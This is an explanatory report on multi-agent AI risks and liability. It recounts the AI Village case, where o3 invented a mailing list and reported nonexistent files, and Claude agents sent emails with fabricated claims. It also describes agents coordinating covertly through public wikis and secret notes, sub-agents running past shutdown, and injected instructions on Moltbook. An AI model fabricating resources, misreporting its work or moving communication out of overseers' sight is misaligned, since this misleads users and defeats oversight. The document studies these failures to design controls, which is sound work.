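The AI Village is a public experiment run by the non-profit Sage through its AI Digest project. It gives AI models their own computers, email accounts and memories, along with a group chat and shared files, and sets them open-ended goals. In May 2025 the goal was to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. Four agents eventually worked on it for two hours each weekday: OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.

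According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, o3 invented a mailing list of 93 people and told Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet took this as an instruction to create a file and made an empty one called "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93", named after the story. All four agents then spent four days trying to recover the list, although several people repeatedly told them it had never existed. Opus tried to rebuild it from its own mailbox and produced a list of the agents and the project's helpdesk. AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, a timeline summarised by a model, adds that o3 reported digital fingerprints for files that weren't there.

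The search took about a sixth of the agents' working time on the project. The event still took place, and 23 people came. The damage was small because the agents only searched, but an agent with an email account can send made-up information to strangers. Later in 2025, Claude agents in the Village tried to send about 300 emails, most of which contained fabricated claims, such as partnerships with charities. The agents had also made up most of the addresses, so only dozens of the emails arrived.

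AI Digest thinks the list spread because the other agents tended to take o3's claims at face value and save them to memory. In *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, Tekofsky calls this "sycophantic agreement". The agents came from three companies, so mixing suppliers didn't stop the list from spreading.

Tekofsky warns that the Village shows what can happen, but not how often. Newer models seem to invent less, and by the end of 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 hadn't shown o3's habit of making up resources. But inventions can still spread in the same way. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes how agents repeatedly summarise their memories until only the conclusion is left. An agent that reads the summary later can't tell whether the conclusion came from a real file or a guess.

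### Where a control might have acted

In their Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues use the Village as a case study and suggest several controls, none of which they consider a clean fix. The table matches these and other controls to the steps of the case. Nobody has rerun the case to see whether the controls would have worked.

| Step | Possible control | Weakness |
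|---|---|---|
| o3 told Sonnet to look up the list | A form for requests that requires a working link to the file | o3 could have linked to the wrong file |
| Sonnet created an empty file | A label saying that Sonnet made the file and had no source for it | Agents may ignore the label |
| Other agents took the file as proof | An alert to a person about a file without a source | Somebody has to read the alerts |
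| The agents saved the list to memory | Regular checks of memories against original records | Takes time, and needs records that agents can't edit |
| The agents kept searching after people corrected them | A person with the power to stop the search and correct the memories | Most of the time may already be gone |
| o3 kept inventing things | Removing o3 | Doesn't remove what other agents remember |

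The form seems to offer the most protection for the least effort. Ordinary software can check that a link opens a file with 93 names, and that check would have rejected o3's request in under a second. Correcting the agents afterwards was much harder. On day 73 of the Village, an organiser was still telling them that some sign-ups they believed they had lost had never existed, and that they had probably all saved one agent's invention to memory. The project eventually removed o3 for repeatedly spreading false information, but AI Digest dates o3's final memory to day 241.

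### Approving agents one at a time

Looking for a file that a colleague has mentioned is sensible, and a test of Sonnet alone would probably have found nothing wrong. The failure required o3's false claim, a shared folder and several days of saved memories. This is why Reid and colleagues argue that a group of agents can be unsafe even if each agent is safe on its own. An approval process like MSD's, which sorts agents one by one, could miss this danger.

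Errors can also build up along a chain of agents. If five agents work in sequence, each introduces an error in 2 percent of cases and none corrects another's, the chance of an error in the result is:

1 − 0.98^5 = 9.6%

If a company approved each agent as 98 percent reliable, the whole process would be only about 90 percent reliable. This figure assumes that agents don't correct each other, which is only slightly too pessimistic. In an experiment by Barrak that Reid and colleagues cite, one agent planned a task, another carried it out and a third criticised the result. A bad plan was the strongest predictor of failure, and the later agents fixed only a small fraction of earlier errors.

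Many errors arise when one agent hands work to another in ordinary prose. Reid and colleagues give the example of a contractor who asks a company chatbot for a trip to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot passes the request to a booking agent without saying where the contractor lives. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive at head office, as travellers usually are, and books a business-class seat from the wrong airport. If the chatbot had to fill in a form that included the departure airport and cabin class, the booking agent would see that both were blank and ask for them.

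Fixed formats are among the most useful controls in the report, and a small firm can afford them. They catch missing information much better than wrong information, because a chatbot can still fill in the wrong airport. Reid and colleagues therefore also recommend comparing the final result with the user's original request. They suggest asking whether the job needs agents at all, since ordinary software that calls a language model at set points can fail in fewer ways.

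### False agreement and two checkers

Agents can also settle on the same wrong answer and treat their agreement as evidence that it is right. Sometimes they make the same mistake separately. In a study cited by Reid and colleagues, Kim and colleagues evaluated more than 350 language models and found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. In other cases, agents persuade each other. Developers train models to be agreeable, so an agent may give up a correct answer when most of the group prefers another.

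Using models from different companies helps mainly with mistakes that agents make separately. In the Village, only o3 invented the list and the others adopted its claim, so having different models could do little to help. To reduce persuasion between agents, a deployer can have each agent answer before it sees the other answers, change the order in which agents contribute, or tell one of them to argue against the majority. *Crazy Agent Scale* (Wroblewski, 2026) reports a software developer's observation that reviewer agents that haven't seen the earlier discussion regularly spot options the original agent missed. This is only an anecdote, but hiding the discussion is easy to try.

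Shared mistakes make a second checker much less valuable. Suppose the furniture wholesaler has two agents, A and B, that check invoices, and each misses 10 percent of errors:

share missed by both = share A misses × share of those that B also misses

| For every 1,000 wrong invoices | A misses | A and B both miss | Share missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B make independent mistakes | 100 | 10 | 1% |
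| B misses half of what A misses | 100 | 50 | 5% |
| B misses everything A misses | 100 | 100 | 10% |

B misses 100 invoices in every row. In the middle row, it misses 50 of A's 100 and another 50 that A catches. Testing A and B separately would give the same results in all three cases, even though ten times as many errors get through in the last row as in the first. To tell the cases apart, the wholesaler can give both agents the same 200 planted errors and count how many they both miss. It should expect about 2 shared misses if their mistakes are independent and about 10 if B misses half of what A misses.

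A person and a model can also miss the same problems. In Anthropic's experiment with Claude Code, the testers refused only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the automated checker missed. If their mistakes had been independent of the checker's, they would have refused about 16.

### Requests through a better-authorised agent

The Five Eyes agencies' procurement example involved an attacker, but agents can create a confused deputy problem without one. Suppose the wholesaler's customer service agent can't issue refunds but can send messages to the payment agent. An angry customer demands a $900 refund, the service agent asks the payment agent to send it, and the payment agent does so because it has permission to make payments. Each agent has used only its own permissions, but no employee has approved the refund.

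Language models are especially prone to this because their training generally doesn't teach them to question the authority behind an instruction, as Reid and colleagues explain. Where agents can start other agents, an agent that lacks a permission may also get around this by starting another that has it.

One remedy is for each agent that delegates a task to pass on only the authority the task needs, so that least privilege applies to every agent in the chain. Suppose the owner lets a purchasing agent spend up to 5,000 dollars on timber by Friday. The agent asks a second agent to compare prices, and gives it access to catalogues but no money. The purchasing agent then authorises an ordering agent to spend 4,200 dollars at one sawmill. The system has to subtract that 4,200 dollars from the purchasing agent's own limit. Otherwise the purchasing agent could authorise ten ordering agents to spend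 4,200 dollars each, or 42,000 dollars in total.

The other remedy is to check authority again whenever an agent does something that needs special permission. For the 900-dollar refund, the payment system should check for an employee's approval of that refund and not count another agent's request as approval. These checks have to be in the payment system because a payment agent that trusts the service agent's request may also trust its claim that the owner has agreed.

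### Sub-agents that outlive their supervisor

Chan and colleagues worried that stopping an agent could leave its sub-agents running. Suppose a supervisor starts five sub-agents and each of them starts five more, all working on a market survey. An employee stops the supervisor at six on Friday evening and goes home, and the other 30 agents keep running until eight on Monday morning. If each costs 2 dollars an hour, the bill is:

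30 agents × 62 hours × $2 = $3,720

The money may be the lesser problem if the agents can also email customers all weekend.

Reid and colleagues recommend that a supervisor pass on any shutdown signal to its sub-agents. But the signal may not arrive, for example if the supervisor crashes before sending it, so they also suggest time limits and caps on the number of agents and the resources they use. If every agent stops after four hours unless someone renews it, the bill is at most 240 dollars. A spending cap has to cover the whole group, because 30 agents with a limit of 50 dollars each can spend 1,500 dollars. The platform, not the agents, should enforce these limits.

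### Testing the whole group

A deployer can find some of these failures before launch by running all the agents together in a closed environment. Reid and colleagues suggest starting with a few agents and a few permitted actions, then deliberately introducing faults. Testers might switch off a sub-agent, corrupt a message between two agents or give them contradictory data, and see whether the group contains the fault or makes it worse. A small firm could recreate the Village's error by telling one agent that a folder contains a customer list when it doesn't, and timing how long the others search for it.

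The tests have to run long enough for false memories to spread, and testers have to repeat them because the same agents can behave differently each time. A few runs can miss a rare failure, just as a small audit at Dayos can miss a rare error. If a failure occurs in one run out of 20, testers need 59 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it, which gets expensive with many agents. Reid and colleagues concede that existing tests are much simpler than real use and that no good standard exists yet. They present their controls as options for deployers and don't measure how much harm each one prevents, so the argument for using them is based mostly on how they work.

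### Three settings

All these controls assume that the deployer runs every agent involved. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings by the rules that the interacting agents have in common:

| Setting | Example | What the deployer can do | What the deployer can't do alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| One organisation | The wholesaler's own invoice and payment agents | Inspect, test and stop every agent | Very little is out of reach |
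| Several organisations under shared rules | A purchasing agent in an online marketplace | Control its own agents and use the marketplace's procedures | Inspect or stop other companies' agents, or reverse a deal |
| Open environment | An agent that deals with unknown agents on the web | Control its own agents and refuse to deal with others | Find out reliably who runs another agent |

Mistakes are harder to undo when several organisations are involved. In one of the report's examples, a company lets its agent spend up to 20,000 dollars on servers in a marketplace. During several days of negotiations, an employee realises that the limit should have been 10,000 and corrects it. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. Inside one company, a manager could cancel the order, but here the seller may already have shipped the servers, and the company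 has to go through the marketplace's dispute process. A cooling-off period before deals become final would help, but only the marketplace can require one.

The marketplace also has to deal with failures that benefit the deployer. Assad and colleagues, whom Reid and colleagues cite, found that after German petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms, margins rose by roughly 36 percent in places with two or three competing stations. Those algorithms weren't language models and had no explicit way to communicate. Pricing agents could learn the same behaviour, and a seller whose profits are rising has little reason to look for it. The marketplace can watch for prices that rise together and suspend the agents responsible.

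In an open environment, nobody can impose such rules on everyone. On Moltbook, a social network for agents, researchers found 506 attempts in 72 hours to plant instructions for other agents to follow. Other researchers found that only about 17,000 people were behind its more than 1.5 million agents, or nearly 90 agents per person. Fifty good reviews from fifty agents may therefore all come from one seller. Reid and colleagues advise treating every unknown agent as potentially hostile. A deployer can give its own agent a narrow job and few tools, or let it do more and rely on voluntary systems for checking identities and reputations. Those systems are still immature, so the first option is safer for now.

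A deployer can end up in a harder setting without choosing to, for example if a shop builds a customer service agent for people and its customers then start sending their own agents. Company size gives little protection. A five-person firm with a public chatbot may already be dealing with strangers' agents, and departments of a large company can behave like separate organisations when they compete for the same budget.

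### How often companies connect their agents

Reid and colleagues found that in mid-2026 organisations had plenty of agents but still rarely coordinated them deliberately. The main exception was coding tools, which start several worker agents for parts of a task. Some customer service systems passed a query from one agent to another, but often only one was active at a time. The finding is a rough guide because it comes from conversations with a selection of companies, mostly in fields such as insurance, finance and online marketplaces.

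Other evidence is mixed. In July, PYMNTS's *Super Agents Are Connecting What Enterprise Software Kept Separate* (2026) reported that the clothing company Levi Strauss was connecting its HR, finance, IT and retail agents through one interface, although agents can share an interface without giving each other work. Digitalisation World's *Enterprise AI* cites a 327 percent rise in the use of multi-agent systems over four months of 2025. That figure comes from Databricks, which sells software for building them, and growth can be fast when the starting number is small. In September, Lazzaro (2026), in *Agentic AI early adopters have failed, pivoted, and learned these 3 lessons*, found that companies including Adobe and Salesforce were learning to use fewer, more targeted agents. Software developers are doing the opposite. Wroblewski describes several who, in November, demonstrated systems that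 run large numbers of agents together. Planned coordination is therefore probably still uncommon outside software, but that may soon change.

Agents can also coordinate without anyone planning it. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, describes OpenAI agents that were supposed to be doing a web research test. They discovered that they could edit public wikis and spent weeks exchanging thousands of messages there to work on the test together. A month earlier, Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) had reported on a separate case that ended in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. These were a developer's own agents, but office agents also share folders, calendars and databases. A company that believes its agents work separately should list every place where one agent can write and another can read, and remove any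 write access the job doesn't need.

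## Who answers for an agent's actions: Air Canada and PwC Singapore

Suppose a travel company's customer service agent mixes up two customers called Martin, and its booking agent then cancels the wrong customer's hotel room. The office manager had authorised both agents to change bookings, but nobody approved this cancellation. The customer who arrives to find the hotel full has a claim against the travel company, and it doesn't matter to him which agent made the mistake.

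The company needs good records to find out which agent caused the problem, and permissions and approvals to find out who authorised the action. The law determines who must compensate Martin, while the company's own rules determine which employee should have prevented the mistake.

### The chatbot's refund promise

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver. The airline offered reduced fares to people travelling because of a death in the family. Its chatbot told Moffatt that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of buying the ticket, but the same answer linked to a page where the airline ruled out such claims. Moffatt bought tickets in both directions and applied within a week. Air Canada refused to pay, although an employee admitted that the chatbot had used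 "misleading words".

Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. According to the decision, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, said this amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity and called it "a remarkable submission". Rivers held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot, and that customers had no duty to check one part of the site against another. The airline had to pay 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, 36.14 in interest and 125 in tribunal fees, a total of 812.02.

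Moffatt won on negligent misrepresentation, which requires a company to have been careless about whether what it tells a customer is true, so the ruling didn't make Air Canada liable for every mistake its chatbot might make. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about what kind of chatbot it used, which made it hard to show that it had been careful. A company that could produce test results and regular audits would have had a better defence.

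The case also concerned a chatbot that gave information, not an agent that acts. Moffatt bought the tickets, and airline staff handled the refund request. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes the decision as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but some have reasoned similarly. Schneier's *AI and Liability* (2026) reports that a German court held Google liable in June for its AI search summaries and rejected the defence that users can check the facts themselves.

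### Laws and rulings on agents that act

Since January 1, 2026, California's Civil Code section 1714.46 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Baker Botts, a law firm, calls the ban narrow but targeted. Defendants can still argue that something else caused the harm or that nobody could have foreseen it. Each published incident makes it harder to argue that the harm was unforeseeable. After the PocketOS incident, a company that leaves a powerful token where a coding agent can read it would struggle to make that argument about a deletion.

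In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of lawyers, published *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a statement on how existing law treats AI harms. Freshfields explains that it starts from the premise that AI systems have no legal personality, so people and companies have to answer for them. According to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, the more a system does without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable. But Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* reports that developers of general-purpose models won't usually be liable for harms they couldn't foresee. If a company builds its own agent on a bought model, a court would probably treat the company as the agent's developer. The statement, which Lavy, Munden and colleagues drafted, isn't law and covers only harm that nobody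 caused deliberately.

The most direct ruling on an agent's actions came from an American appeals court in August 2026. Perplexity, an AI company, offers an assistant that can act on Amazon's website for a customer with an Amazon account. Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. A lower court temporarily barred the assistant from the site, but the appeals court lifted the ban. The judges reasoned that the assistant "is a tool, not a person", so the user, rather than Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*).

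The judges limited the ruling to the meaning of "access" in those two laws. Ballard Spahr (2026) advises retailers that they can still enforce their terms of service and bring contract or tort claims (claims for harm outside a contract). Law professor Eric Goldman adds, in a comment on McCarthy's article, that a provider could still become the legally responsible party if it does enough to help its users, but that nobody knows how much help is enough.

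The tribunal held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot, whereas the appeals court treated Perplexity's customers as the ones who had "accessed" Amazon. The results don't conflict, because the tribunal was deciding who should have made sure the information was right and the appeals court was deciding who had entered a computer system. The appeals court's reasoning creates a risk for organisations that deploy agents built by another company. If the furniture wholesaler sends such an agent to buy from a website whose terms forbid agents, the website's owner may have a claim against the wholesaler.

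The vendor may also have to answer for an agent's actions. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* describes a case against Workday, which sells software that screens job applicants. The court let discrimination claims proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as an agent, in the legal sense, of the employers that used its software. The decision didn't settle whether Workday was liable.

Frankfurt Kurnit also explain how a company can be bound by an action no employee approved. If the wholesaler puts a sales agent on its website and the agent offers a 30 percent discount on 200 chairs, a customer may reasonably believe that the wholesaler authorised the offer. Lawyers call this apparent authority. If the wholesaler notices the mistake and takes the customer's money anyway, a court may treat that as approving the discount afterwards, which is called ratification. Somebody therefore has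 to check unusual deals before the company accepts payment.

### PwC Singapore's four roles

These rules mostly determine which company answers to an outsider. The company still has to decide which of its own people are responsible. PwC Singapore, part of the accounting and consulting network, has done this for a system that drafts sections of internal reports. IMDA's framework includes the system as a case study. A user chooses the sections, and three agents, mostly in sequence, find source material and write a draft within seconds. The agents can also go back for more material or restructure the text.

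Suppose a consultant asks for a section on how much capital a payment company must hold. The regulator raised the minimum from $100,000 to $250,000 in March, but the draft gives the old figure. The consultant approves it, and a colleague uses the report to advise a client, who then raises too little money. The table shows the duties PwC gives each role and a circumstance in which those duties would not have been met.

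| Role | Duties | When the wrong figure would be its failure |
|---|---|---|
| Use-case owner | Confirms that the system suits the job, and answers for its responsible use and for human oversight | Consultants had five minutes to check 30 pages |
| Technology risk team | Advises on risks, access rights and data sources | It never raised the danger of outdated documents |
| AI Factory, which builds the system | Designs, maintains and monitors it, and manages updates | The agents found the new rule, but the draft gave the old figure |
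| End users and specialists | Check and approve each draft before anyone relies on it | The consultant had time to check the figure and didn't |

The consultant was the last person who could have caught the error. PwC's guidance is that reviewers should treat every output as a first draft and check its accuracy, so the consultant answers for approving a wrong figure. But if the system makes the same mistake for ten consultants, the company needs to know where the figure came from, because telling each of them to read more carefully is a poor remedy.

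If the error came from an old document in the knowledge base, PwC's updates to its templates when regulations change would not address it. The AI Factory connects the agents to approved knowledge bases and the risk team advises on them, but none of the four roles is clearly responsible for removing outdated documents. PwC may have assigned that job elsewhere. A company copying the scheme should write down who is responsible for it. Tracing two or three hypothetical errors like this one before launch is an easy way to find such gaps.

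The use-case owner answers for the overall arrangement, including whether people have enough time to review, because a manager who sees drafts arrive in seconds may expect finished reports soon afterwards. This internal division of responsibility doesn't affect the client, who hired PwC and would bring any claim against the firm. The case study comes from PwC and doesn't report how many errors each role has caught.

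A ten-person firm could fill the four roles without a department for each. The owner could be the use-case owner, an outside IT contractor could build the system and advise on its risks, and whoever uses a draft could check it. The weakness is that the contractor would be advising on the risks of their own work.

### Shared logins and missing records

PwC could work out which role had failed only if it knew which document the agents had used. The travel company from the start of this section has the same problem. If its two agents and three employees all log in to the hotel's system as "bookings", the hotel's records show only that "bookings" cancelled the room. Any of the five could have done it, so an employee who cancelled the wrong Martin's room could blame an agent.

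Separate agent identities solve that part of the problem, but the company also needs a record of what the agents sent each other. If the log left out the customer service agent's request, the booking agent would appear to have cancelled a room for no reason, and engineers might spend a week repairing the wrong agent. IMDA therefore wants companies to record each delegation of authority clearly.

A sufficient log entry for the cancellation might look like this:

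| Question | What the log records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Which agent caused it? | The agent and its version | Booking agent, version 14 |
| | The request it acted on | Request 5512 from the customer service agent |
| | The information it used | Customer record 7730 |
| | The action, time and result | Cancelled booking 9041 at 14:02, confirmed by the hotel |
| Who authorised it? | The person who granted the permission | Office manager |
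| | The permission and its limits | Cancel bookings worth up to $500, until June 30 |
| | Any approval of this action | None required |
| Who answers for it? | The accountable owner on that day | Head of bookings |

From this entry, the company can see within minutes that the customer service agent chose the wrong customer record. It can also see that the office manager had allowed cancellations without approval, which may be more useful to know.

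American regulators may soon ask for similar records. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, said in a September 2026 speech that "audit trails tell the real story". Zweifel-Keegan concludes in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that companies will need logs that nobody can alter, showing who authorised a task, what permissions the agent had and what limits applied. This is one commentator's interpretation of the speech and not a legal requirement.

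Ferguson also said that when AI companies claimed a system had escaped human control, the audit trails later showed it doing what it had been told. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, points out that PocketOS doesn't fit this pattern neatly. Its agent broke its written rules but never exceeded its access. A log of instructions alone would make the agent look like the only cause, while a record of permissions would also show the token that made the deletion possible.

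Full records cost money to store and may contain customers' private data, so the level of detail should depend on what the agent can do. For an agent that only searches public web pages, recording the time, the agent and the request is probably enough. If several agents' actions were harmless on their own but together caused a loss, even a complete log would list those actions without showing how to divide the blame. The travel company's log also covers only its own systems, so if the hotel's agent had released the room by mistake, only the hotel could show why.

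### Owners who can't stop the agent

A company can name an accountable owner just to have somebody to blame. Suppose it names a junior product manager as the owner of a payment agent that the IT department runs. One Saturday, the agent starts paying invoices twice. The manager notices but lacks the access to shut it off, and nobody in IT answers the phone. The company can then blame the manager for the duplicate payments, even though nobody else tried to stop them.

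Brinsa, a business commentator, proposes assigning responsibility more fairly by asking who created the dangerous condition and who could reasonably have prevented the harm. In one of Brinsa's examples, a user asks an agent only to draft a reply to a customer's complaint, but the deployer has connected the agent to customer records and outgoing email, and the developer has set it to send messages without confirmation. If the agent reveals private information, the user's request doesn't explain the leak. The deployer could have prevented it by restricting the agent's access, and the developer could have prevented it by requiring confirmation.

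A company can meet this objection by giving the owner real power, or by choosing an owner who already has it. The owner should be able to stop the agent at any hour, reduce its permissions, refuse a launch or a new permission, and read the logs. The owner also needs enough influence to get reviewers the time they need. PwC's use-case owner has to ensure appropriate oversight, but the AI Factory designs and maintains the system. That arrangement works only if the owner can tell the AI Factory to switch the system off and the AI Factory has to comply. A company can test this by asking each owner to stop their agent on a Sunday without calling anyone.

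The owner's seniority should also depend on how much harm the agent could do. Most companies already limit how much an employee may spend without a superior's signature, and they could use the same limits to choose owners for agents. If one failure could cost $2 million, the owner should be someone authorised to sign a $2 million contract. A team leader can own an agent that sorts support tickets. This rule would also discourage careless grants of permission, because each one might require a more senior owner, who would presumably ask why the agent needs it.

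In a small firm, the boss usually has authority over the agent already but may not understand the agent well enough to use that authority. Large companies have plenty of experts but divide the authority among departments. A senior owner in a large company can also end up with 50 agents and not know what most of them do, so the company needs to limit how many agents each person owns.

### Duties that depend on harm

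Under the EU's AI Act, legal duties depend on what a system is for. Deployers of high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess people's credit, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. They must also keep any logs they control for at least six months. The requirement for authority is close to the answer above, because it rules out an overseer who can only watch.

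These duties don't apply yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the Act's high-risk rules to December 2, 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. For AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, the date is August 2, 2028. A company that deploys a hiring agent today therefore has about a year to prepare, although other laws, such as those against discrimination, already apply.

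The Act's "high-risk" category also differs from the scope of harm. A coding agent that could delete a company's only customer database generally isn't high-risk under the Act, because its purpose isn't on the list, but the company still has good reason to treat it as dangerous.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. Agent Liability EU's *Who is liable when an AI agent makes a mistake* explains that a defective AI system can lead to strict liability under the directive, so the victim doesn't have to prove carelessness. The directive compensates individuals, so a company that loses its own business records can't rely on it.

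Strict liability matters because careful companies will still have failures. Hawthorne's *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* asks whether negligence law is adequate if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk that an agent harms outsiders. Suppose a removals company tests its booking agent, caps its permissions and reviews its work, and the agent still sends a family's furniture to the wrong city. If those precautions amount to reasonable care, the family might have no negligence claim and would have to rely on its contract. A neighbour whose driveway the lorry blocked for two days would have no contract to rely on.

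Making the deployer pay even when it wasn't negligent would protect the neighbour. It would also give the company a reason to give agents fewer risky jobs, not just to do those jobs carefully. The cost would fall hardest on small firms, which can't spread a rare large loss over thousands of customers. A reasonable compromise might be to reserve strict liability for uses where one failure can do serious damage to outsiders, and apply ordinary negligence law to low-risk uses such as appointment reminders.

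### Contracts and insurance

A deployer that has to compensate a customer may try to recover the money from the vendor. IMDA advises settling each side's obligations in the contract, including security, performance guarantees and data protection. If the contract leaves gaps, the deployer should reconsider whether it can tolerate the risk.

The vendor's share may be small. Goryachev (2026), in *Who Pays When Your AI Agent Signs the Wrong Check?*, cites an insurance industry report that found standard vendor contracts cap damages at 12 months of fees. For a loss above the cap, the deployer's share is:

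deployer's share = loss − (12 × monthly fee)

If a firm pays $1,500 a month for an agent that causes a $200,000 loss, the vendor owes at most $18,000, a year's fees, and the firm bears the other $182,000, even if the vendor was entirely at fault. The cap depends on the agent's price, not on how much harm it can do, so the firm is most exposed when a cheap agent has broad permissions. The firm could try to negotiate, but a vendor has little reason to rewrite its contract for a customer who pays $18,000 a year, so reducing the agent's permissions is usually more realistic.

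Large buyers have more influence, and Goryachev reports that their legal and purchasing teams now ask for kill switches, audit trails and advance notice of model changes. These terms are probably more useful than a slightly higher cap, because they help the buyer prevent a loss or prove who caused it. Notice of model changes gives the buyer time to repeat its tests before the new model starts handling payments.

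Deployers shouldn't assume that insurance will cover their agents' errors. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reports that insurers, like courts and regulators, are leaving businesses to pay for their chatbots' errors. Before giving an agent access to money or customer records, a firm should describe the agent to its insurer and ask for written confirmation of what the policy covers. If the policy excludes the agent's actions, the firm should limit the agent's permissions so that it could afford the worst possible loss itself.
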